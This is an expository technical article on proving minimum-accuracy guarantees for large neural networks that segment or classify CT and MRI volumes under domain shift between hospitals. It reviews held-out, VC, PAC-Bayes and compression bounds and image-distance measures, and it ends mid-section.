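# Formal guarantees of minimum accuracy under domain shift for large neural networks on volumetric medical images

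## What a guarantee of minimum accuracy would have to state

Computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produce three-dimensional images of the inside of the body, and neural networks now help to interpret them. Some networks outline organs or tumours, and others flag disease. *nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026) notes that regulators have approved more than 1,400 AI algorithms for medicine, over three-quarters of them for radiology. Developers train a network on scans from some hospitals and then offer it to others, where the scanners, patients and labelling habits differ. Any such difference is a domain shift, and it tends to reduce accuracy. Across seven transfers of this kind, the score of the strongest network in that study fell from 84.4 to 74.9 on a hundred-point measure of overlap.

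A formal guarantee of minimum accuracy under domain shift would be a mathematical proof, completed before the network is used, that its accuracy at a new hospital will not fall below a stated floor. Unlike a test, which measures accuracy on particular scans, the proof would also cover scans that nobody has taken yet, but it would depend on assumptions. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) wrote that deriving guarantees one can both compute and use was an unresolved challenge for deep networks.

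### The images and the networks

A CT scanner measures how much of an X-ray beam passes through the body from many directions. Software then reconstructs the image by inverting the Radon transform, which maps an object to its projections. An MRI scanner samples the spatial frequencies of the image, and software recovers the image with an inverse Fourier transform. *Model-Based and Data-Driven Strategies in Medical Image Computing* (Rueckert and Schnabel, 2019) explains that, to speed up MRI scans, operators often record fewer samples than full recovery needs, and the reconstruction software fills the gap with a prior assumption, such as constant intensity within regions. Two hospitals can therefore obtain different images of the same anatomy before any network processes them.

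The result is a grid of voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. A chest CT has tens of millions of them, according to *EXACT* (2026). *Segment Everything, Materialize Nothing* (Isensee, Wasserthal and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset in which the median whole-body CT measures 512 × 512 × 381 voxels, or about 100 million in total.

A segmentation network assigns a class, such as liver, tumour or background, to every voxel. In the usual design, the 3D U-Net, one series of convolutions shrinks the image step by step to gather context, a second series restores the resolution, and a last layer computes a score for each class at each voxel. Standard software moves a window across the scan, runs the network on one patch at a time, blends the overlapping scores and picks the highest-scoring class for each voxel. A classification network gives one answer, or a list of findings, for the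 whole scan, and its input is often larger than one of these patches. According to *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026), the chest CT model CT-CLIP takes volumes of 240 × 480 × 480 voxels, or about 55 million input numbers.

Networks in current use vary widely in their number of weights (also called parameters), the values that training adjusts. TotalSegmentator, a tool that outlines 117 structures in CT, uses networks of about 30 million weights. *MedNeXt-v2* (Roy, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the paper's own networks of 62 and 247 million and a competing network of 440 million, and mentions designs of up to 1.4 billion. The two models of Harsy and colleagues have 102 and 674 million. The package nnU-Net fits a U-Net to each dataset, so networks under that name also differ in size, with 27.66 million weights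 in *NeuroSeg Meets DINOv3* (2026) and 102.35 million in *LightMedSeg-ISLES* (2026).

The running example is a single patch of 128 × 128 × 128 = 2,097,152 voxels and a 3D U-Net with tens of millions of weights. Roy and colleagues treat this patch size as standard, and the network is among the smaller ones a hospital might encounter. A proof should be easier for this example than for a whole scan, which is what a hospital cares about. Resampled to a spacing of 1.5 mm, the median whole-body CT above needs at least 45 such patches to cover it, and more when they overlap.

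### Domains, risk, accuracy and Dice

Let $x$ stand for a scan and $y$ for its correct label, which may be a diagnosis or a complete outline. A domain is a probability distribution over pairs $(x, y)$; it fixes how often each kind of scan turns up and with which label. The source domain $S$ is the distribution from which the training data came. The target domain $T$ is the distribution at the place where the network will be used. For a network $h$ and a loss $\ell$ that scores its mistakes, the risk on a domain $D$ is the expected loss:

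$$R_D(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,\ell(h(x), y)\,]$$

With the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, accuracy is $\mathrm{Acc}_D(h) = 1 - R_D(h)$. Nobody can observe the risk directly, but a hospital can measure the empirical risk, which is the average loss on a finite number of labelled scans. It may have no labelled scans from the target domain.

Right-or-wrong scoring suits a diagnosis and suits an outline badly. Take a lesion of 1,000 voxels in the running patch. A network that marks nothing at all gets 99.95% of the voxels right. Researchers therefore score outlines by overlap, most often with the Dice score. For a predicted region $M$ and a reference region $G$ it is

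$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|M \cap G|}{|M| + |G|}$$

and runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions (many papers multiply it by 100). The network that marks nothing scores 0. One that marks 1,000 voxels, 800 of them correctly, scores 0.8. Since 1 − Dice also lies between 0 and 1, it can take the place of the loss in any theorem that asks only for a bounded loss. Theorems that rely on answers being simply right or wrong do not carry over, and Breitholtz and Johansson, like much of the theory, study binary classification.

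Studies of 3D classifiers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen scan with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. This measure compares pairs of scans and does not depend on a decision threshold, so a high value does not guarantee a minimum accuracy.

### How one hospital differs from another

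*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) classifies domain shifts by which part of the data-generating process has changed. In its notation, $Z$ is the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly, $X$ is the image of that anatomy, and $Y$ is the label. Four of its types of shift matter most here.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
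| Scanner and protocol (acquisition shift) | The image that a given anatomy produces, $P(X \mid Z)$ | Training scans come from a 3-tesla research MRI scanner; the clinic has a 1.5-tesla machine |
| Patient mix (population shift) | The anatomies that turn up, $P(Z)$ | Most training patients were old; the new hospital treats many young adults |
| Disease prevalence (prevalence shift) | The share of scans with each label, $P(Y)$ | Half the training scans show cancer because the study balanced cases and controls; at a screening centre one in twenty does |
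| Labelling practice (annotation shift) | The label that a given image receives, $P(Y \mid X)$ | One centre's radiologists include the swelling around a tumour in the outline; another's leave it out |

Castro and colleagues add manifestation shift, in which the same disease looks different in the body, as it might where patients arrive at a later stage. Hospitals rarely differ in only one respect. In the brain-tumour case used for the first two examples, the scanner and the patients' ages change together, and the mix of tumour types changes with age.

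A change in prevalence alone can greatly change accuracy. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) documents this danger for several common scores. Suppose a network correctly identifies 90% of diseased scans (its sensitivity) and 70% of healthy ones (its specificity). Even if the scanner and the appearance of both diseased and healthy scans stay the same, its accuracy falls from 80% when half the scans show disease to 71% when one in twenty does.

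Differences in labelling practice pose another problem, because a network can score poorly while doing exactly what its developers trained it to do. If the source hospital would outline 1,000 voxels of a tumour and the target hospital would add a rim of 500, a network that copies the source practice perfectly scores a Dice of 0.8 at the target. Studying the images alone would not reveal this difference. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than relabelling some of the data or making explicit assumptions about how the labels changed.

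Much of the theory assumes covariate shift, in which the distribution of images changes but the correct label for a given image does not. Sources disagree about which differences between hospitals fit that description. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) classifies scanner changes as covariate shift, while Castro and colleagues treat scanner changes separately and match covariate shift to a change in patient mix. The second view seems safer. If a weaker scanner blurs small nodules until they resemble blood vessels, the same blurred spot is a nodule more often at one hospital than at the other, so the relationship between image and label has changed. A change in prevalence has the same effect wherever the image leaves the diagnosis in doubt.

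### The statement itself

What a hospital would like to have is this:

$$\Pr\big[\,\mathrm{Acc}_T(h) \ge a \ \text{ for every } T \in Q\,\big] \;\ge\; 1-\delta$$

A guarantee of minimum accuracy would state that, with confidence $1-\delta$, target accuracy is at least $a$ for every target domain in a set $Q$. This specifies the quantity being bounded, the set of domains and the confidence, but the guarantee would also have to state its assumptions.

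The quantity consists of the score and the level $a$. The guarantee must specify whether the score counts voxels, patches, scans or patients, because an average can hide failures. A mean Dice of 0.8 could come from a Dice of 0.8 on every scan, or from perfect outlines on four scans in five and a complete miss on the fifth. Averages over findings can hide failures too. In *Big, Bright, or Invisible*, Chevli, Brandt and colleagues (2026) tested ten 3D CT models on three sets of chest scans, one of them from a hospital that none of the models had met in training. Every model detected implanted devices easily. But on a scale where 1 is perfect and a score near 0 is no better than chance, the models reached only about 0.05 for ground-glass nodules and 0.02 for part-solid ones, which are small and faint. A network could therefore meet a floor on average accuracy across findings while missing most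 of these nodules. At the screening centre with one diseased scan in twenty, declaring everybody healthy is 95% accurate, so a floor of 0.9 guarantees very little there. A floor of 0 guarantees nothing, and theorists call the corresponding bound on risk vacuous.

The choice of $Q$ determines how much the guarantee covers. If $Q$ contained every conceivable distribution, no useful $a$ would exist, since performance under an unconstrained shift can be arbitrarily poor, as Castro and colleagues point out. A narrow $Q$ can make the proof almost trivial. For example, if $Q$ contains all hospitals that differ from the source only in prevalence, accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it can never fall below the smaller of the two. The network described above therefore has a floor of 0.7 at every one of these hospitals, given its true sensitivity and specificity. The same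 reasoning applies to mixtures of known scanners. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) simulated scanner shifts by changing the proportions of two machines in a collection of chest X-rays. If nothing else varies, accuracy on any such mixture is at least the accuracy on the worse machine. A third machine lies outside $Q$, so the proof does not cover it. These proofs are sound, but they do not provide the guarantee that someone buying a network for a new hospital wants.

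Confidence refers to the random draw of the data behind the statement, not to the probability that the next patient gets a correct answer. With $\delta = 0.05$, a procedure repeated on fresh data would produce a false floor at most one time in twenty. The position of "for every" in the formula also matters. If it is inside the bracket, one draw of data must yield a floor that is true at all the hospitals together. If it is outside, each hospital has up to a 5% chance of a false floor, so a failure at one of twenty hospitals would be unsurprising. Dividing the 5% equally among the twenty restores the joint guarantee, but each hospital then needs 99.75% confidence, which takes more data or a lower floor. The sample size is the number of patients, because the 45 or more patches of one CT share a scanner, a body and a radiologist, so 100 scans make a sample of 100 even if they contain billions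 of voxels.

The assumptions do not appear in the formula, yet most of the weight rests on them. Without labels from the target hospital, a guarantee has to come from the observed data plus some premise about how the source and target domains relate, and theorists have proved that no method escapes the need for one. Breitholtz and Johansson adopt two:

$$T(y \mid x) = S(y \mid x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad T(x) > 0 \Rightarrow S(x) > 0$$

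The left-hand condition is covariate shift. The right-hand one, overlap, requires that any image that can occur at the target hospital can also occur at the source. They call these strong assumptions and add that no statistical test can verify covariate shift. Overlap looks doubtful if the target hospital uses a type of scanner absent from the training data. If either assumption is false, the theorem is still valid, but its guarantee doesn't apply to that hospital.

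In addition to stating the four parts, a guarantee must let someone calculate $a$ in practice. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore examine how tight each bound is, whether its terms can be estimated from available data, and whether it can be computed for a real network.

### Four weaker statements

Researchers also use "guarantee" or "certificate" for four narrower claims, which are useful but don't answer the hospital's question.

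Some proofs concern one scan. They establish that the output of the network stays the same for every image within a certain distance of that scan:

$$h(x') = h(x) \quad\text{whenever}\quad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le r$$

A stability guarantee for a single scan establishes whether a little noise or a small deliberate alteration could have changed the network's answer for that patient. It doesn't take the correct label into account, so a network that declares every scan healthy is perfectly stable even though it misses every case of disease.

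Statements about new data from the same domain do involve the label. They have the form $\mathrm{Acc}_S(h) \ge a$ with confidence $1-\delta$, which amounts to a $Q$ with $S$ as its only member, so even a correct one applies only to the training hospitals. They address whether the network has learned something that carries over to the next patients there or has merely fitted the scans it was trained on. Developers often check this with a held-out test set, but Castro and colleagues warn that repeated use of the same test set lets information leak into the design, so that the reported performance becomes unrealistic over time.

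Closest in form to the wanted statement is a floor for all domains within a given distance $\rho$ of the source:

$$Q = \{\,T : d(S, T) \le \rho\,\}$$

A buyer can use it to see how much accuracy could be lost if the new hospital differs by no more than $\rho$. The difficulty is that somebody still has to show that the hospital lies within that radius, using the same distance $d$ as the theorem. If $d$ compares only images, the rim of 500 voxels in the labelling example adds nothing to the distance but still lowers the Dice score by 0.2.

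The last claim concerns one hospital that supplied a random sample of labelled scans. Here $Q$ contains only that hospital, and the question is whether the network performs well enough there. The claim needs no assumption about how the hospital relates to the source, because the sample already reflects the hospital's scanner, patients, prevalence and labelling practice. But the hospital has to collect and label the scans first, and the result does not transfer to other hospitals. Strictly, it also stops applying if the hospital replaces its scanner, because the new machine creates a new target domain.

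## Bounds that assume no domain shift

Without domain shift, the new hospital's scans and labels come from the source domain $S$, like those of the training hospitals. If the developer keeps some labelled patients out of training, a proof of minimum accuracy then takes a few lines and works for a network of any size. Proving a minimum accuracy from the training scans is much harder, and most of the theory concerns this problem.

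### Held-out patients

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. A developer sets aside $n$ patients, trains the network without them, and computes its average loss $\hat R(h)$ on them. With confidence $1-\delta$,

$$R_S(h) \;\le\; \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 600 patients and 95% confidence, the margin is $\sqrt{3.00/1200} = 0.05$. A network that diagnoses 540 of the 600 correctly therefore has an accuracy of at least 0.85 on the source domain. *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (Sicilia, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses the two-sided version, which bounds accuracy from above as well as below. This version replaces $1/\delta$ with $2/\delta$, which increases the margin for 600 patients to 0.055.

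The number of weights does not appear in the formula because the proof treats the network as a fixed rule that produces one loss per patient. With 1 − Dice as the loss, a mean Dice of 0.85 on the 600 patients proves an expected Dice of at least 0.80. The patients must be independent draws from $S$, and the developer must choose the network before looking at them. A developer who tries 100 networks on the same 600 patients and keeps the best has to replace $\delta$ by $\delta/100$, which increases the margin from 0.05 to 0.08.

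The sample size $n$ is again the number of patients, because neighbouring voxels are not independent. If each of the 600 patients supplied one patch of the running example's size, counting their 1.26 billion voxels instead would wrongly shrink the margin to about 0.00003. In the extreme case, where a network outlines some patients perfectly and gets every voxel wrong in the others, those voxels provide only 600 independent observations.

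The voxels in a real scan are neither fully dependent nor independent, so a theorem could in principle count them as partly independent samples. Boll and Schnörr (2023), in *On Certified Generalization in Structured Prediction*, derive a bound that tightens with both the number of images and the number of pixels in each. The bound requires a model of how the pixels depend on one another. Data alone can't supply this model, because even a large dataset contains hardly any images that share the same values at many pixels. They instead assume that a particular kind of transformation turns independent noise into the images and labels, and they summarise the remaining dependence in a matrix with a row and a column for every pixel. For the running patch, this matrix would have more than four trillion entries. Their loss is also an average over pixels, unlike the Dice score. They describe the work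 as a preliminary step and leave numerical questions aside, so for now a hospital has to use its number of patients as the sample size.

### Counting the networks that training could have produced

Holding out patients leaves fewer for training, and a rare-disease dataset may contain only a handful. A bound computed from the training scans would let the network learn from every patient. However, Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to those scans, because training selected the network for its performance on them. A network that had memorised them all would have an empirical risk of zero and might still fail on the next patient.

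One remedy extends the correction for 100 candidates to every network that training could have returned. If there are $N$ of them and $m$ training patients, the margin becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

A U-Net with 30 million weights, stored at only two bits per weight, has $2^{60{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so $\ln N$ is about 42 million. A margin of 0.05 would then require about 8 billion patients, roughly the world's population.

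Theorists usually treat weights as real numbers, which makes $N$ infinite, and measure the richness of an architecture by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of inputs to which networks of that architecture can give every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. Sicilia and colleagues estimate it very roughly as $W \log W$ for $W$ weights, ignoring constants and the number of layers. For 30 million weights, this is about 520 million. The margin shrinks roughly as the square root of the VC dimension divided by $m$. Even without the constants, 2,300 training images would give a margin of around 470, far above the maximum possible risk of 1. A developer would need more than 500 million patients to bring the margin below 1, and about 200 billion to bring it down to 0.05.

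The problem is worse for outlines, because VC dimension is defined for yes-or-no answers, and a two-class patch has $2^{2{,}097{,}152}$ possible answers if each possible outline counts as a separate one. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) lists bounds that use more refined measures of size, based on margins around the decision boundary and on norms of the weights. It reports that these bounds also become vacuous for the networks normally used on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of small and medium-sized photographs.

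### The objection to uniform convergence

VC bounds are a type of uniform convergence bound, in which a single margin must hold for every network in a class at once. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) points out that this includes the worst network. Researchers therefore hoped to shrink the class to the networks that training produces, but Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that even this can fail.

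They began with an experiment on five-layer networks that classify handwritten digits. As the training set size $m$ grew, test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, but two well-known bounds on that error, both based on weight norms, rose at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. They used one example per training step, and the bounds scaled better with $m$ when the batches were larger.

The proof uses a linear classifier. Each input has a short part that reveals the class and a long part of random noise, with many more noise dimensions than training examples. Training adds the examples together, so the weights store the signal plus the noise from every training example. On a new input, the signal adds 4 to the score of the correct class. The stored noise adds almost nothing because it is unrelated to the new input's noise, so the classifier is almost always right.

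If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example, the stored noise matches it with the wrong sign and contributes about −32. This outweighs the 4, so the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed dataset is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform bound may exclude only a small share of datasets, and they must be the same ones for all classifiers. Nagarajan and Kolter show that, whichever datasets are excluded, the bound must still hold for some classifier on its reversed dataset. The margin must therefore cover the gap between that classifier's true error of nearly 0 and its observed error of 1 on the reversed dataset. They found the same behaviour in a two-layer neural network trained to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped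 its label, the network misclassified all of the moved points, although its test error kept falling as the training set grew.

The scope of this result is debatable. It concerns two-sided bounds, although the paper uses the same examples to extend it to PAC-Bayes bounds, which the next part covers. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) restates the case and concedes that uniform convergence may still work when training explicitly penalises large weights, as many developers do. Another objection comes from classical theory, in which uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) replies that there is no contradiction, because a problem can need uniform convergence to be learnable in general while one algorithm does well on one distribution without it. Nagarajan and Kolter present the resemblance between realistic deep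 networks and the linear example as a conjecture. They also suggest that other researchers had obtained good bounds for compressed or randomised networks because these modifications may remove the stored noise. None of this affects the held-out test, because the network is fixed before the patients are drawn.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds replace the count of possible networks with a measure of how far training moved the weights. They cover a randomised network, which draws new weights from a probability distribution for each scan.

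The developer first chooses a distribution over weights, the prior $P$, without using the $m$ scans that will enter the bound. A typical choice is a normal distribution around some starting weights, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.01 for each. Training then produces a second distribution, the posterior $Q$, centred on the trained weights. Despite the names, nobody has to apply Bayes' rule. The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If both are normal with the same $\sigma$, and their centres for weight $i$ are $\mu_i$ and $\mu_{P,i}$, it is

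$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P) = \sum_i \frac{(\mu_i - \mu_{P,i})^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Finally, the developer draws many networks from $Q$ and averages their losses on the $m$ scans to obtain $\hat R(Q)$. The version of the theorem by Andreas Maurer, on which most recent work builds according to *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025), states that with confidence $1-\delta$, for every posterior at once,

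$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\Vert\,R_S(Q)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \ln\sqrt{4m}}{m}$$

where $\mathrm{kl}(q\Vert p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ compares two error rates. A computer solves this for the largest risk that satisfies it. A looser form is easier to read:

$$R_S(Q) \;\le\; \hat R(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \ln\sqrt{4m}}{2m}}$$

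If the observed risk is 0.10 and the right-hand side of the first inequality is 0.005, the loose form gives a bound of 0.15 and the exact form gives about 0.133.

The number of weights no longer appears explicitly in the formula, but it still affects the bound through the KL term. If training moves each of 30 million weights by one standard deviation, the KL term is 15 million, and with 1,150 scans the loose margin is about 80. Training from a random start moves the weights a long way, so a prior centred on that start usually gives a useless bound.

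A data-dependent prior avoids this problem. The developer splits the training data, trains the prior on one part, and computes the bound on the other. Because the prior already performs well, the posterior can stay close to it. The theorem requires only that the prior be independent of the scans used to compute the bound, so the posterior can still be trained on both parts.

### Skin images, and the absence of volumes

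Sicilia and colleagues brought this method to medical imaging, using skin-lesion images from the ISIC 2018 challenge. About 2,300 images were labelled for outlining lesions and 9,000 for classifying them. For outlining, they trained a full-sized U-Net and a light version with 3% of its weights. For classification, they trained a ResNet-18, a standard network with more than 10 million weights. They trained each prior on half the images for 30 epochs (passes through the data), trained the posterior on all the images for 90 more, and computed the bound on the half that the prior had not seen. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on 90% of the images and applied the two-sided Hoeffding bound to the other 10%. All bounds had 95% confidence.

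The PAC-Bayes bounds were non-vacuous for both tasks, and the U-Net bound was a lower limit on the Dice score itself. The Hoeffding bounds were slightly better, and the ordinary networks also performed slightly better than the randomised ones. Bounds based on VC dimension would have been useless here, so the PAC-Bayes result was an advance. Sicilia and colleagues believed it was the first non-vacuous bound for a randomised deep network on such a small segmentation dataset.

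A rough calculation suggests that the success came mainly from the prior. Testing on a tenth of 2,300 images gives a Hoeffding margin of about 0.09. For the loose PAC-Bayes formula to match that margin with 1,150 images, the KL term must not exceed 11. A network of 30 million weights reaches this limit if each weight moves by less than a thousandth of a standard deviation. The exact formula allows a somewhat larger KL term, but nearly all the learning must still have happened while the prior was being trained. Most of the guarantee therefore comes from the prior's performance on images it had not seen, which makes the method more like a held-out test than the theory suggests.

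The bound also applies to the randomised network, whereas a hospital would normally install fixed weights. How much the added noise lowers performance depends on the network. When Sicilia and colleagues increased the standard deviation of the prior, the U-Net maintained its performance up to 0.03 but deteriorated suddenly at 0.04, while the ResNet-18 and the light U-Net deteriorated steadily. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* notes that techniques exist for transferring a bound to a single network drawn from the posterior.

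Comparable bounds for CT or MRI volumes are hard to find, if any exist. The formula has no term for input size, so the third dimension is not itself an obstacle. The shortage of labelled patients is a more serious problem. Sicilia and colleagues note that their 2,300 images are more than is common in fields such as brain imaging, and they leave open how well the method would work with far fewer. If 300 labelled volumes were split in half, leaving 150 for the bound, the loose margin would be at least 0.14, its value when the KL term is zero. Holding out a tenth of the volumes instead would leave 30 patients and give a wider Hoeffding margin of 0.22. PAC-Bayes could therefore be useful here, but for an observed Dice of 0.85 it would guarantee about 0.7 at best.

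### Networks with hundreds of millions of weights

Since 2023, researchers have published non-vacuous bounds for far larger networks than a 3D U-Net. The bounds for language models are again based on counting possible networks, but networks with shorter descriptions get a larger share of the total. The compressed size of the trained network therefore replaces the $\ln N$ of the earlier formula. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) used extreme compression to obtain the first such bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion weights. The sample consisted of whole documents, and the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

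*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens, which are words and word fragments, as data points instead. Having 1.2 trillion tokens allowed much milder compression. For LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights, stored at two bits each, the paper proves an error of at most 58.3% in predicting the next token, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. By the formula, the model's size accounts for roughly 20 percentage points of that 58.3%. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) states that the bound depends on the number of weights per token, which stays near 1/20 when developers enlarge a model and its training data in the usual proportion. By comparison, a U-Net with 30 million weights trained on 1,000 patients has 30,000 weights per patient.

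The 2024 bound, which counts tokens as samples, covers new continuations of contexts in the dataset but not new contexts. An equivalent bound that counts voxels in CT would cover new labels for patients already in the training set, so it would be of little use for new patients.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports non-vacuous bounds for 30 unaltered ImageNet networks with up to 600 million weights. For one network with a validation error of 0.2, the upper bound on the error was 0.3. The computable formula is the training error plus a correction that depends only on how the examples are spread over regions of the data space, and the theorem allows the network to depend on those examples. These two properties seem incompatible, because large networks can memorise random labels perfectly. The training error on such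 data would be zero, so the formula could certify a low error rate on labels that nobody can predict. The result seems valid only for a network chosen independently of the examples used to compute the bound, and in that case Hoeffding's inequality gives a tighter one.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, bound error without analysing the network's weights. They use the last internal layer of a frozen pretrained network to represent each image as a point, and classify a new image by a vote among the nearest labelled points. They test this classifier on about 10,000 held-out images. On ImageNet, the error bound is nearly the same for the DINOv2 network with 304 million weights (23.1%) and the one with 1.1 billion (23.5%). They also certify complete networks trained from scratch by adding the held-out error of the nearest-neighbour vote, its disagreement with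 the network, and the change in the network's answers when a fifth of the training data is left out.

| What the bound covers | Labelled data in the bound | Measured error | Proved limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 (Göring and colleagues) | 50,000 images, in five parts | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 (Göring and colleagues) | 50,000 images, in five parts | 19.4% | 44.6% |
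| Nearest-neighbour vote on DINOv2 with 1.1 billion weights, ImageNet (Göring and colleagues) | About 10,000 held-out images | 21.2% | 23.5% |

The tightest bound in the table comes from the method closest to a plain held-out test. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) likewise describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from a train/test split. For small datasets, fitting very little to the new data is more promising. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) derives bounds over the choice of prompts for a large model with frozen weights, and *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) reports non-vacuous bounds with few labelled examples. A similar approach might work for frozen networks pretrained on CT, with the labelled patients used only to fit a small final layer.

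When the domain stays fixed, a network with many weights can still have a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The large number of weights rules out bounds that must account for every network the architecture could represent, and it makes bounds computed from training data loose unless training on those scans changes the network very little. The main limit is the number of independent labelled patients. But every bound in this section assumes that the next patient comes from the same distribution as those patients. Göring and colleagues also report results on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection used to test distribution shift, but they rebuilt and tested the classifier with labelled images from ImageNet-V2 itself. Extending a guarantee from the training hospitals to another hospital, with PAC-Bayes or any other bound, requires an additional term for the difference between them.

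## Measuring how far two sets of medical images differ

That term has to come from data available before anyone has labelled scans at the new hospital. Methods usually take a set of unlabelled scans from the source domain $S$ and another from the target domain $T$, and return a single number for how far apart the two sets are. Most first convert each scan $x$ into a list of numbers, its features $\phi(x)$, which may describe brightness, texture or the internal responses of a neural network, and then compare the features of the two sets. Because these methods use no labels, every one of these distances is zero when the domains differ only in labelling practice.

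### Training a classifier to tell the hospitals apart

One approach is to train a separate classifier to guess which hospital a scan came from. If $\varepsilon$ is its error rate on held-out scans, half of them from each hospital, the proxy A-distance is

$$\hat d_A(S,T) = 2\,(1 - 2\varepsilon)$$

A classifier that performs at chance has $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and gives a distance of 0, while perfect separation gives 2. The classifier two-sample test works the same way but reports the classifier's accuracy or the area under its ROC curve (AUC).

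The scans must be held out because a linear classifier on the 2,097,152 voxels of the running patch can separate almost any 200 training scans perfectly, even if all of them come from one hospital. With 100 held-out scans, the Hoeffding margin on $\varepsilon$ at 95% confidence is 0.12, which becomes a margin of 0.49 on the distance, whose maximum is 2. A low measured distance is also weak evidence that two hospitals are alike, since a better classifier might have separated their scans. This is a problem for a guarantee, which needs an upper limit on the distance.

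A high proxy A-distance is easy to obtain but hard to interpret. *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues, 2026) compared six collections of heart ultrasound images. A logistic regression using 380 handcrafted features identified which collection an image came from with a balanced accuracy of 97.1%, and 87 whole-image features alone gave 95.4%. Image-classification networks trained for the same task often relied on how the images were cropped and framed. When a classifier separates collections almost perfectly, the proxy A-distance is close to its maximum and can't rank new hospitals by how much their images differ from the training images.

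### Maximum mean discrepancy and Wasserstein distance

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of scans within each hospital with their similarity across the two. If $u, u'$ are the features of two source scans and $v, v'$ those of two target scans, all drawn independently,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(u,u') + \mathbb{E}\,k(v,v') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(u,v), \qquad k(u,v) = e^{-\lVert u-v\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

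A common choice for the bandwidth $\sigma$ is the median distance between scans. If $\sigma$ is tiny, every scan resembles only itself, and if it is huge, all scans look alike. Elyasi and colleagues calculate a new bandwidth for each pair of datasets, so their MMD values for different pairs are not quite on the same scale. The simplest estimate of MMD² is also too high on average for small samples, because it includes each scan's similarity of 1 to itself. With 50 scans in each sample and a typical similarity of 0.6 between different scans, two samples from the same hospital would have an MMD² of about 0.016 on average instead of 0.

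The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance by which one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other. For a single feature it equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions:

$$W(S,T) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \lvert F_S(t) - F_T(t)\rvert \, dt$$

If every scan becomes 10 units brighter, the distance in brightness is 10. The distance is harder to estimate across many features at once. The error of the estimate shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ scans and $d$ features, so with ten features, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many scans. Researchers often avoid this problem by calculating one distance per feature and averaging them, as Elyasi and colleagues did, but the average doesn't measure differences in how features relate to each other. For example, suppose noise rises with brightness at one hospital and falls with it at another.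 If each feature taken alone has the same distribution at both hospitals, the average distance is zero.

Stacke, Eilertsen and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology*, applied this average to the inside of the task network. A convolutional filter produces a map of responses to an image, and they take the mean of that map for each of the $L$ filters in the last convolutional layer. Their representation shift is the average Wasserstein distance between the distributions $p_{S,i}$ and $p_{T,i}$ of these means:

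$$R(S,T) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} W(p_{S,i},\, p_{T,i})$$

Stacke and colleagues' measure requires access to the network and some of its training data, which a hospital buying a finished product may not get. It also gives every filter equal weight, although later layers may depend heavily on a few of them. Stacke and colleagues found a clear negative correlation between the measure and accuracy, but not a one-to-one relationship, and they attribute this to the later layers.

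### Fréchet distance and handcrafted features

The Fréchet distance treats the features at each hospital as normally distributed, with means $\mu_S, \mu_T$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_S, \Sigma_T$. Under that assumption it is a Wasserstein distance with an exact formula:

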